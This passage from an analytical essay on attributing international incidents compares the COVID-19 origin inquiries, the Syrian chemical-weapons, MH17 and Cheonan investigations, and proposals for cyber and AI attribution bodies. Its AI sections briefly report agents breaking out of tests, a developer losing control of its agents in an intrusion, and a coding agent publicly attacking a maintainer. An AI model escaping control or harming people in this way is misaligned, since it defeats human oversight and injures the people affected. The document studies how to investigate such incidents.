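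The joint team rated a route through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", a direct jump from bats "possible to likely", imported frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". One reason for the last rating was that the three Wuhan laboratories working with coronaviruses had "well-managed", high-quality biosafety, according to a summary quoted by Cyprus Mail (2021).

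Ben Embarek acknowledged that the team had not fully investigated or audited any laboratory. It had relied on hours of discussion with laboratory staff and managers. An American intelligence analyst would have had to assign low confidence to a judgement based on those discussions, whatever likelihood they chose. The team's scale did not include confidence, so a reader could easily mistake "extremely unlikely" for the result of a thorough search.

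The team also reached its rankings by consensus, which Ben Embarek presented as a strength. This rule let the Chinese members block any wording they disliked. In August 2021 he told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to include the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the team had had difficulty getting raw data (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). He also thought the assessment of the laboratories was not extensive enough. Axios reported in *Long-awaited WHO-China report inconclusive on coronavirus origins* (2021) that the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already expressed "real concerns" about the method and process.

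Ben Embarek defended the team by saying it had followed the best leads, which pointed to animals. That was a sensible use of two weeks, but the team had seen no laboratory records and could hardly have found leads in them. It would have done better to leave the laboratory hypothesis unranked. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included laboratory audits.

### What the published data can show

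Researchers outside China have done a lot with the data that did come out. Worobey, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, mapped the homes of most of the 174 December patients. The homes were closer to the market than Wuhan's population distribution would predict, even for patients with no known link to the market. Positive swabs from the market were concentrated where traders sold live mammals.

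The main criticism is that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. A link to the market was one of the early criteria for diagnosis. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses* answers that living nearby was never a criterion, but WHO's advisory group still considers some bias possible, for instance because hospitals near the market supplied more data. In *Was Wuhan the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), many of them at Chinese institutions, questioned whether the outbreak had started in Wuhan at all.

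Even a perfect map of the COVID-19 patients would prove less about the outbreak's origin than Meselson's map of the Sverdlovsk patients did, because COVID-19 spreads from person to person. An infected visitor could have started an outbreak around the market, just as an infected raccoon dog could. Wuhan's disease control centre had also moved its laboratory to a site near the market in early December 2019.

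Early SARS-CoV-2 viruses belong to two lineages, A and B, that differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to bat viruses, which suggests that it came first, but B was more common early on, especially at the market. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar and colleagues (2022) simulated epidemics that began with one infected person and found that few produced a family tree like the real one. They concluded that the virus had jumped from animals to people at least twice, first with lineage B in about mid-November 2019.

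Two jumps would fit a market full of infected animals better than a laboratory accident, which would have to happen twice. But readers found errors in the code, and a correction in 2023 cut the factor by which the data raise the odds of two jumps from about 60 to about 4. That still supports two jumps, but it is far from decisive. A virus halfway between lineages A and B would weaken the case further, because one lineage could then have evolved from the other in people. *Recently reported SARS-CoV-2 genomes suggested to be intermediate* found in 2025 that two candidates had probably evolved later.

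Chinese officials took 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and 73 tested positive for the virus. Foreign researchers got access to the genetic data only in 2023. In a 2024 study, Crits-Christoph and colleagues reanalysed the data and found DNA from raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and palm civets at stalls where swabs also contained the virus. SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, calls this the most compelling evidence so far that the virus jumped from animals to people.

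The animal DNA in the market samples shows that susceptible animals were there, but not that they were infected, because a sick trader could have left the virus on the same surfaces. In a separate analysis, the American virologist Jesse Bloom found that the amount of virus in the samples correlated more strongly with DNA from fish, which don't catch it, than with DNA from susceptible animals. By January, people had probably spread the virus throughout the market.

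### Deleted and withheld data

In March 2020 researchers at Wuhan University uploaded partial virus sequences to a US National Institutes of Health database, and in June they had them withdrawn. Bloom (2021), in *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data*, describes discovering that the sequences were missing, finding the files on Google's cloud servers, and reconstructing 13 partial sequences. He argued that these supported the idea that the viruses from the market were not fully representative of those in Wuhan early in the epidemic.

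The Chinese researchers and government have given conflicting reasons for the withdrawal. As Bloom recounts in *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree*, the researchers told the database that they were updating the data and had submitted it elsewhere, but neither was true at the time. After he published, the Chinese government said a journal's copy-editing error had led the researchers to think they should delete the data.

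The withdrawal looked suspicious, and a deletion is a good reason to look for copies, but it is weak evidence of what they contain. *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data* (Débarre and Hensel, 2025) dated the samples to 30 January 2020, later than hundreds of sequences researchers already had. If that date is right, the recovered sequences can add little about how the outbreak began.

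China has still not provided several things that WHO asked for:

- 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020, which researchers had uploaded to a Chinese database
- details of the animals in Wuhan's markets and of any tests at the farms that supplied them
- staff health records, safety audits and research records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control laboratory

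Other governments have been secretive too. WHO asked for the data behind American intelligence reports but did not get it, and Germany replied that its own report was unfinished.

### Rival verdicts, 2025 and 2026

SAGO met 52 times before publishing its assessment on 27 June 2025. It concluded that the available evidence favours a jump from animals to people, but that it could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident without the missing records. Tedros said in a statement from WHO (2025) that "all hypotheses must remain on the table."

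The evidence SAGO could weigh was lopsided. Patients and market stalls had left data that outsiders could study, while whatever evidence the laboratories hold has stayed inside them. The larger pile of published evidence for an animal origin is therefore partly a result of what China let out. (It is still evidence, and supporters of a laboratory origin have produced nothing comparable.)

Politics also affected the group itself. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be named as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. One of the remaining authors objected to evaluating a laboratory origin at all. In a later *Nature* comment, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the 27 original members stood by the conclusion.

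American intelligence agencies disagree with each other. All of them reject the idea that China developed the virus as a weapon, but their judgements on its origin are split:

| Agency | Most likely origin | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Infected animal | Low |
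| One further agency | Undecided | None given |

Tallying the answers in the table is not much use, because the FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same answer for different reasons, and only the FBI has more than low confidence in its answer. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that the country's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95% in 2020. The service has not published its evidence.

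In April 2025 two governments claimed to know the origin of COVID-19. The American government replaced its COVID-19 information sites with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. *Lab Leak* argues, among other things, that the virus has a feature not found in nature and that all cases stem from a single introduction. SAGO disputes the first argument because furin cleavage sites occur in other coronaviruses. Whether there was only one introduction is still an open question.

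The page also attacks "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", a March 2020 paper whose authors wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages that congressional investigators later published show that some of them had taken such scenarios seriously a few weeks earlier. They reply that new evidence changed their minds. Even if it did, the evidence at the time did not justify such a firm statement, and the statement has made it easier to portray scientists who favour an animal origin as dishonest.

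At the end of the same month, China's government published a white paper. According to SAGO, the government argues in it that the virus reached Wuhan on imported frozen goods and that China's part of the search for the virus's origin is finished. The government also proposes investigating laboratories in other countries. SAGO found no new evidence in the paper for the frozen-goods theory. In a Chinese survey of more than 55 million samples from the frozen-goods trade in 2020 and 2021, only 1,455 were positive, although the virus had by then spread worldwide.

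The dispute resurfaced in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released 67 documents. Her office (ODNI) announced the release in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, checked these claims against the documents and found that none of the documents identifies an American-funded virus that became the COVID-19 virus. One email chain even shows officials rejecting Fauci as an outside reviewer because he would seem to have a conflict of interest.

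A May 2020 assessment in the release deserves more attention than the accusations. In it, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, judged that the conditions for an accidental leak of a modified virus existed in Wuhan. According to IANS (2026), they gave "equal weight" to a laboratory and a natural origin. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, notes that they did not conclude that a leak had occurred. Their position was defensible at the time, but the public could not read it until six years later.

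### How AI evidence differs

Investigators of the port attack would have one advantage over SAGO, because a language model cannot have a natural origin. Few organisations can train a model capable of such an attack. The investigators would still have to determine whether the incident was deliberate or accidental.

AI evidence is also much easier to share than tissue samples, which run out and can be in only one laboratory at a time. Logs can be copied exactly, so the three port countries, China and the United States could each have the complete record within a day. Bloom could recover the Wuhan sequences because they were digital files and a copy had survived in another company's storage.

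Meselson could still find graves, witnesses and weather records thirteen years after the outbreak, but vendors may delete their logs within weeks. If access to a developer took six months to negotiate, as the Wuhan visit did, few logs might be left. Investigators should therefore start with copies that the suspect does not control. Records held by the ports and by network and hosting companies in other countries, for example, would serve much the same purpose as the airport's wind records.

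A log is easier to forge than a map of graves, because an engineer only has to edit a text file. Hashes deposited beforehand would expose the edit, but a developer could still hand over only the genuine logs that support its story, just as the Soviet doctors shared only the genuine photographs that supported theirs.

The biggest difference between an AI incident and these outbreaks is that investigators can run a model again, whereas nobody can rerun November 2019 in Wuhan to see whether the virus came from a laboratory or a caged animal. With the weights, instructions and tools, investigators could run the same agents in a copy of the original test a thousand times and count how often they broke out. If the model was open-weight, the Chinese and US governments could each do this on their own computers without trusting the other. For an unreleased model, they would depend on the developer,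 much as WHO depended on the Wuhan laboratories.

Reruns can easily miss rare behaviour, though. If agents break out in one run in a thousand, a hundred reruns have about a 90% chance of showing no breakouts, but a developer that runs thousands of tests would still see one fairly often.

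## Neutral investigators and their record

The scientists who went to Wuhan for WHO came from many countries, but the Chinese side had a say in their terms, their data and their wording. An inquiry can be neutral in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

- Who appoints the investigators?
- Who pays them?
- Who supplies the evidence?
- Who can stop the inquiry or block its report?
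- Can investigators who disagree publish their reasons?
- May the inquiry name a culprit?

Anyone can usually answer these questions from an inquiry's mandate, budget and report, which is easier than judging the investigators' characters. The table gives rough answers for five inquiries into chemical attacks during Syria's civil war, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010.

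| | Joint Mechanism, Syria | OPCW team, Syria | Safety inquiry, MH17 | Criminal investigation, MH17 | *Cheonan* inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appointed it | UN Secretary-General | OPCW director-general | Dutch Safety Board | Five governments | South Korea |
| Who paid | UN members | OPCW members | The Netherlands | The five governments | Mainly South Korea |
| Main evidence | Samples, witnesses, governments | Samples, witnesses, governments | Wreckage, governments | Wreckage, Ukrainian intercepts, public photographs | Wreck, South Korean navy, allies |
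| Who could stop it | Any permanent member of the Security Council | No single state | No outside state | No outside state | South Korea |
| Published dissent | None | None | Other states' comments | Defence arguments in court | None |
| Could name a culprit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. Early in the Syrian war, its fact-finding mission there could report whether someone had used them, but not who. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with support from both Russia and the United States, set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible, as Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts.

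The Mechanism blamed both sides. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, it found that the Syrian government had repeatedly used chlorine and had used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, and that the militant group ISIS had used mustard gas. Impurities in samples from Khan Shaykhun, the town attacked with sarin, matched the chemicals that Syria had surrendered in 2014. Even samples that the Syrian government had supplied contained sarin.

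Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the airbase the attacking aircraft had allegedly used. Both were real gaps, but neither explains why the impurities matched.

Russia ended the Mechanism with three vetoes in less than a month. The first came on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records 11 votes for renewal and two against, with China and Kazakhstan abstaining. Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November. UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* reports that Russia blocked even Japan's proposed 30-day extension the next day. The mandate then expired.

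Governments that wanted the work to continue took it to the OPCW, where two-thirds of the members voting can decide a matter and no member has a veto. In June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team. Russia and Syria opposed it (Arab News, *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds*).

In its fifth report, for example, the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more (OPCW, 2026). The team had 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. It gave the physical evidence to laboratories and specialists who had not worked on the case before. They examined the corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, partly to test whether somebody could have staged the scene.

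The team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. It may establish facts, but not criminal guilt or a breach of the treaty. It names a culprit if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the culprit was responsible, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. In the port case, the invented figures give a 79% probability that China was responsible. An investigator could arguably name China under this standard, and at that probability would be wrong about one time in five.

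Syria refused to cooperate with the team until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government let it in, which gave inspectors an unusual chance to check earlier findings against the suspect's own stores. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. Some were bombs of the kinds dropped on Khan Shaykhun and on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The Mechanism had blamed Assad's government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the identification team had blamed it for the one on Ltamenah. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the new government has also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

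The inspectors examined the weapons directly, so they did not have to rely on the word of Assad's successors, who are his enemies and have strong reason to incriminate him. In August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). The attributions passed this test, and few others have been tested as well.

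Russia has still not accepted them. In July 2026 it welcomed an agreement within the OPCW to close the Syrian file, according to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا ترحب بتوافق منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية بشأن إغلاق الملف الكيميائي السوري* (2026), but supporting the closure does not mean accepting the file's contents.

The OPCW has been weakest in handling dissent. In 2019, its fact-finding mission concluded that an attack in the town of Douma had probably involved chlorine. Leaked documents later showed that two inspectors disputed this conclusion. The director-general replied that the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He may well have been right, and in 2023 the OPCW's identification team attributed the attack to a Syrian helicopter. But because the public learned of the objections through a leak, the OPCW seemed to have something to hide. It would have done better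 to publish them in the report with a response.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Two inquiries with different purposes began within weeks.

The first was a safety inquiry. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and Ukraine delegated the task to the Dutch Safety Board. Russia sent a representative. The separatists held the crash site, and the Board's staff could not reach it until November. They recovered wreckage, partly rebuilt the aircraft, and found bow-tie-shaped steel fragments in the bodies of the cockpit crew. In October 2015 the Board identified the weapon as a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile,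 specified the type of warhead, and calculated that the launch site was within an area of about 320 square kilometres. It did not say who had fired the missile, but it did conclude that Ukraine, which had delegated the inquiry, should have closed its airspace.

The criminal investigation into the downing of Flight MH17 involved prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. Ukraine was a suspect in Russia's account of events, and it supplied many of the intercepted phone calls. The investigators therefore compared the calls with mobile phone mast records and with photographs and videos that local people had taken of the missile launcher on the road. In 2018 they announced that the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk. Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, had identified the same brigade earlier.

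In July 2015 Russia vetoed an international tribunal for the downing of Flight MH17, so the case went to a Dutch court. In November 2022 the judges convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence and acquitted a third Russian, whose lawyers had contested the evidence. They also found that Russia had "overall control" of the separatists in eastern Ukraine, which is the looser of the two legal tests of control. Nobody has publicly identified the crew that fired the missile.

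Rulings against Russia as a state did not come until 2025. In May the ICAO Council, a body of 36 governments, decided that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, drawing on evidence from the Dutch trial. By then Russia had withdrawn from both proceedings. It called the European judgment void but appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, which suggests that it thought the decision mattered.

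Many countries accepted the accusation against Russia, but even the investigating countries did not all agree. In 2019 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, called the accusation politically motivated, although Malaysian officials belonged to the team that made it.

### The *Cheonan*

An explosion broke the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in two near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea's government ran the inquiry and invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The investigators raised the wreck, studied how the hull had bent and simulated explosions under it. On 15 May, a trawler brought up the propellers and motor of a torpedo with a Korean marking in ink. On 20 May, the inquiry announced its conclusion that a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo.

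The finding is probably right, since the damage fits an explosion beneath the hull and the recovered parts matched a North Korean design. But the accuser had appointed the investigators, most of the foreigners came from its allies, and Sweden, the one country outside those alliances, endorsed only the findings relevant to its own team's work. Officials also had to admit that a torpedo drawing they showed at the announcement was of the wrong model. Shin Sang-cheol, a Korean member nominated by the opposition, argued that the ship had run aground. Prosecutors charged him with defamation, and the courts did not fully clear him until 2022.

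North Korea denied responsibility and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China sent nobody to examine the evidence. Russia sent naval experts after the announcement but never published their report. South Korean newspapers wrote that the experts suspected a mine. In July the Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker and took note of North Korea's denial.

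*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, holds that the *Cheonan* and MH17 inquiries were generally accepted as credible because of their international make-up and published technical details. This overstates the consensus, at least for the *Cheonan*, because China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, did not join it. South Korea could have invited Chinese and Russian experts while the wreck was still in the water. They might still have dissented, but they would have had to explain why they disputed evidence they had watched investigators collect.

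### Proposals for cyber incidents

No body like the OPCW exists for computer attacks. Davis and colleagues, whose study Microsoft paid for, proposed one that excludes governments entirely. They argue that governments often base accusations on intelligence they won't publish, and that member governments would try to shape findings to suit their interests and steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations.

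Their "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations in rival countries. Kaspersky and Huawei are among the suggested sources, alongside Microsoft and CrowdStrike. It would work as follows:

1. A victim asks for an investigation and opens its network to the investigators. Nobody else can start a case.
2. A minority of the members is enough to accept the case, much as four of the nine judges can at the US Supreme Court.
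3. A small team, often fewer than ten people, examines the evidence, and other members try to find fault with the result.
4. The parties concerned see the findings and can respond before publication.
5. The consortium publishes its evidence and its level of confidence, with majority and minority opinions if the members disagree. It recommends no punishment.

The consortium proposed by Davis and colleagues would have better rules on dissent and case selection than any inquiry in the table. The plan's weakness is access to evidence. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the consortium could have seen only half of what happened from the victim's network, and would have had to ask OpenAI for the rest. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases will need government intelligence, and want the consortium to say so publicly in those cases. The plan would also need changes for AI, because the companies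 with the most expertise are often competitors of the suspected developer, or are suspects themselves.

Earlier plans gave states a role. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of governments, and in 2016 Microsoft suggested a public-private body. Shany and Schmitt report that officials and experts at their workshops thought the Atlantic Council's plan risked becoming political, were suspicious of Microsoft's motives, and objected that RAND's plan left governments with little influence over a body that would judge them.

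Shany and Schmitt also found a deeper objection, which is that some governments want the law on cyber operations to stay vague because they think clear rules would restrain only law-abiding states. An attribution body would repeatedly require someone to say what was lawful, and it would take away a government's freedom to overlook an attack when retaliation would be inconvenient. These concerns make sense for a country with strong intelligence agencies, such as the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI.

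Shany and Schmitt therefore suggest designing a body to serve those who would use it: states that cannot investigate for themselves, victims who want other countries to join their accusation, and organisations such as the EU whose sanctions may have to survive a court challenge. The three port countries could easily belong to the first two groups.

A strong state may want outside confirmation too. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, Britain identified the nerve agent as a Novichok, a type Russia had developed, but still asked the OPCW to test samples. The OPCW confirmed the substance but did not say who had used it. Shany and Schmitt infer that Britain wanted the OPCW's credibility, not its expertise. But some twenty allies had begun expelling Russian diplomats before the OPCW published its result, so the confirmation can't have convinced them.

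Other writers doubt that one central body is the answer. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* points out that companies and researchers often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do, and that a new institution would take a long time to set up. ICT4Peace's *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* objects to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear technology is industrial in a way that software isn't. AI is somewhere between the two. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which inspectors could find, but a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives.

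### When an incident would trigger an international response

An investigating body also needs a rule for when to act, or governments will argue about that first. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a set of eight criteria on ten incidents. An assessor asks in turn:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
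3. Did the model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together?
5. Has it done harm of a recognised kind, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done irreversible damage that spreads across borders?
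8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen elsewhere?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads straight to "escalate", even if no one has been harmed yet. So does severe harm that crosses borders.

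Gomez and colleagues rated five of the ten incidents "escalate", including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. They rated two "alert" and the other three "discard". In one of the "alert" cases, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or model. Gomez and colleagues chose and scored the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

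By these criteria, the Hugging Face intrusion would have called for escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, even though the lasting damage was small. The port attack would qualify as severe if idle ports in three countries count as severe harm.

Gomez and colleagues follow only the exclusions in existing law, including the one for military use, so they discarded reports that Israel's army used AI to select targets. If a military unit attacked the ports, the incident might be excluded at the second question for the same reason, but the assessor can't know that a military unit did it until somebody has investigated. An attribution body should therefore ignore the military exclusion, at least until it knows who the operator was.

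Someone also has to notice the incident. Gomez and colleagues found that the early signs of most types of incident are visible almost only to developers, who have the least reason to report them. The victims in the port case would notice at once, but if test agents escaped and did little damage, even well-designed criteria would be useless unless the developer reported it.

### Four candidates for AI

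#### A network of national institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes linking them and China's counterpart in a rapid-response network, with a binding commitment to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. That speed would be valuable because vendors could still preserve logs they would otherwise delete.

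The institutes have the right skills, but each belongs to a government that may be a party to the dispute. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a December 2025 expert meeting, they also have no enforcement powers and depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. An institute that published a damning finding about a developer might not get to test that developer's next model.

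The network's institutes would be most useful for questions that each can answer separately. If the American and Chinese institutes both tested the fragments from the ports against the Chinese open-weight model and got the same result, few people would dispute it. The network would be a poor choice for naming an operator.

#### A UN-mandated panel

The Security Council could create a panel with a strong mandate, but the United States, China or Russia could veto it or end it later, as Russia did with the Joint Mechanism. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which in 2016 created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. The Assembly has also backed a standing arrangement that lets the Secretary-General send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. When he sent experts to Syria under this arrangement in 2013, their mandate was limited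 to whether such weapons had been used, not who had used them.

A similar list of AI experts, whom the Secretary-General could send at a victim's request, looks achievable. The UN's existing scientific panel on AI reviews research but does not investigate incidents. Smaller countries would probably trust a UN team more than any other candidate, but the team could not force a company in California or Hangzhou to open its logs.

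#### Private evaluators

METR entered OpenAI's offices within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, which no UN body could have done. But private evaluators need the developer's invitation, and the best-known ones are American or British. They would therefore be more useful if another body hired them as specialists, much as the OPCW team hires laboratories.

#### A joint bilateral team

The best precedent for a joint team is the commission that investigated why a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea in October 1904. The fleet was on its way to fight Japan and had mistaken the boats for Japanese torpedo boats. Fishermen died, and Britain came close to war, but the two governments agreed to a commission of five admirals instead. Britain and Russia appointed one each, France and the United States chose two more, and those four picked an Austro-Hungarian. Shany and Schmitt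 note that, unusually, the commission could assign responsibility and blame.

The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire was unjustified. The report recorded that the Russian admiral disagreed. It added that the finding cast no discredit on the Russian commander's military qualities or humanity, which must have made it easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation.

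The case is more like an accident with AI agents than a secret attack, because Russia admitted that its ships had fired and disputed only the reason. A government that had ordered the port attack would be much less likely to agree to a commission, and a joint team can't start unless both sides agree.

For the port case, a combination seems best. The United States and China would each appoint one member, the port countries would jointly appoint another, and these three would choose two more from countries outside the dispute. The institutes would do the tests that both sides can repeat. Anyone could add a dissent but not block the report. If the United States or China refused to join, the port countries could ask the Secretary-General for a team and continue with the evidence they had.

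### Whether to keep facts apart from blame

Air-accident investigators work under ICAO's Annex 13, which makes preventing further accidents the only purpose of an inquiry and rules out assigning blame or liability. Gomez and colleagues point out that Annex 13 also applies this principle to near misses. Pilots and engineers talk more freely if their statements won't be used at their trial, and a government can admit a technical failure without confessing to a crime.

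Investigators of AI incidents need this kind of candour too. OpenAI's staff were the most valuable witnesses to the Hugging Face intrusion, but their lawyers will presumably advise them to say as little as possible while California's lawsuit is pending.

But if the incident was a deliberate attack rather than an accident, the port countries will want to know who did it. A rule against naming culprits would also reward the attacker. The fact-finding mission in Syria spent years confirming attacks while the people responsible went unnamed. Investigators also differ on whether separating facts from blame allows them to name the attacker. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team treats the attacker's identity as a fact and leaves only guilt and punishment to others, whereas the Dutch Safety Board did not name the attacker.

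The MH17 arrangement is the best model, with one inquiry into what happened and another into who did it. For an AI incident, the first team would establish which model ran, how the agents got in and how to stop them next time. It could publish within weeks, and it would promise staff that prosecutors could not use what they said in interviews. The second team would identify the operator and any state behind it. Both teams would have the same logs, so that a company could not shield a record from the second team by giving it to the first.

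Two teams cost more than one and may contradict each other. Separating them also doesn't guarantee that their findings will be accepted. Russia disputed the Safety Board's account of the missile even though the Board accused nobody, because the warhead type and launch area already indicated who was responsible. The same would happen if the first team found that the port agents were an unreleased American model, since everyone would know whose they were. Still, a developer is more likely to open its logs to a team that cannot prosecute it, and without the logs the second team may have little evidence.

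### The objection that great powers will ignore the finding

The record strongly supports this objection. Russia rejected every finding on Syria and Ukraine that went against it or its ally. China and Russia declined to endorse the *Cheonan* report. Being named did not stop Assad's government either. It attacked Douma in April 2018, less than six months after the Joint Mechanism had named it as responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

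A finding will therefore not make a guilty great power confess, but its main audience is usually other states, courts and later governments. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, after the identification team had blamed Syria's air force for several attacks. They restored those rights only in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. The European Court's judgment over MH17 rests on evidence that investigators had preserved for more than a decade. The findings on Syria were on file when its government fell and a new one opened the chemical weapons stores.

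The objection leaves out what an innocent great power could gain from an inspection. Shany and Schmitt note that inspection gives states a way to refute false accusations. If a third country imitated China in the port attack, Beijing's denial would persuade almost no one, but China would be cleared if a team with an American member found that someone had hijacked the Chinese unit's server. China can't be sure in advance that a team would find this, and it would have to show foreigners how the unit protected its server, so it might reasonably decide that the inspection would do more harm than the accusation.

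Governments that have taken no side are the most likely to change their minds. In the port calculation, even a damning American intercept had a limited effect on a government that thought Washington might have invented it. That government would not discount a report as heavily if it came from investigators Washington had not appointed and included the evidence and any dissents.

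## Public accusation and the political use of blame

Most governments decide for themselves whether and when to name an attacker and how much evidence to show, without waiting for a neutral team. Their reasons may have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

On 9 November 2026, France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of sabotaging refrigeration equipment at about 700 French supermarkets and other food businesses. Three days later, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, but unlike France, he offered no case that outsiders can examine.

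### The refrigeration attacks

Commercial freezers regularly warm slightly to melt built-up ice. On the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers got into the controllers that manage this process, started defrosting cycles that did not stop, and set the target temperature to 50°C. Food spoiled across the country, and at least 15 sites had fires.

According to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the victims included stores of the Casino, Leclerc, Carrefour and Intermarché groups, several small butchers and a slaughterhouse. The attackers also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. The broadcaster BFMTV put the value of the lost food at several million euros, while Vie publique's *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, a summary on a French government website, puts it at tens of millions.

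The French report of 9 November is five pages long and comes from C4, the same coordination centre that had attributed the Turla campaigns to Russia in July. C4 names the Revolutionary Guards as the sponsor and one of their cyber units, Shahid Kaveh, as the perpetrator. It gives four pieces of evidence:

- The servers used in the attack had also scanned Schneider Electric equipment during the same period, using a technique that Shahid Kaveh has used since at least April 2026.
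- The attackers used the scanning tool FOFA, as the unit usually does.
- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet that C4 associates with the unit, relayed the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026). She opened a judicial investigation into the head of Shahid Kaveh and two deputies, and requested international arrest warrants.

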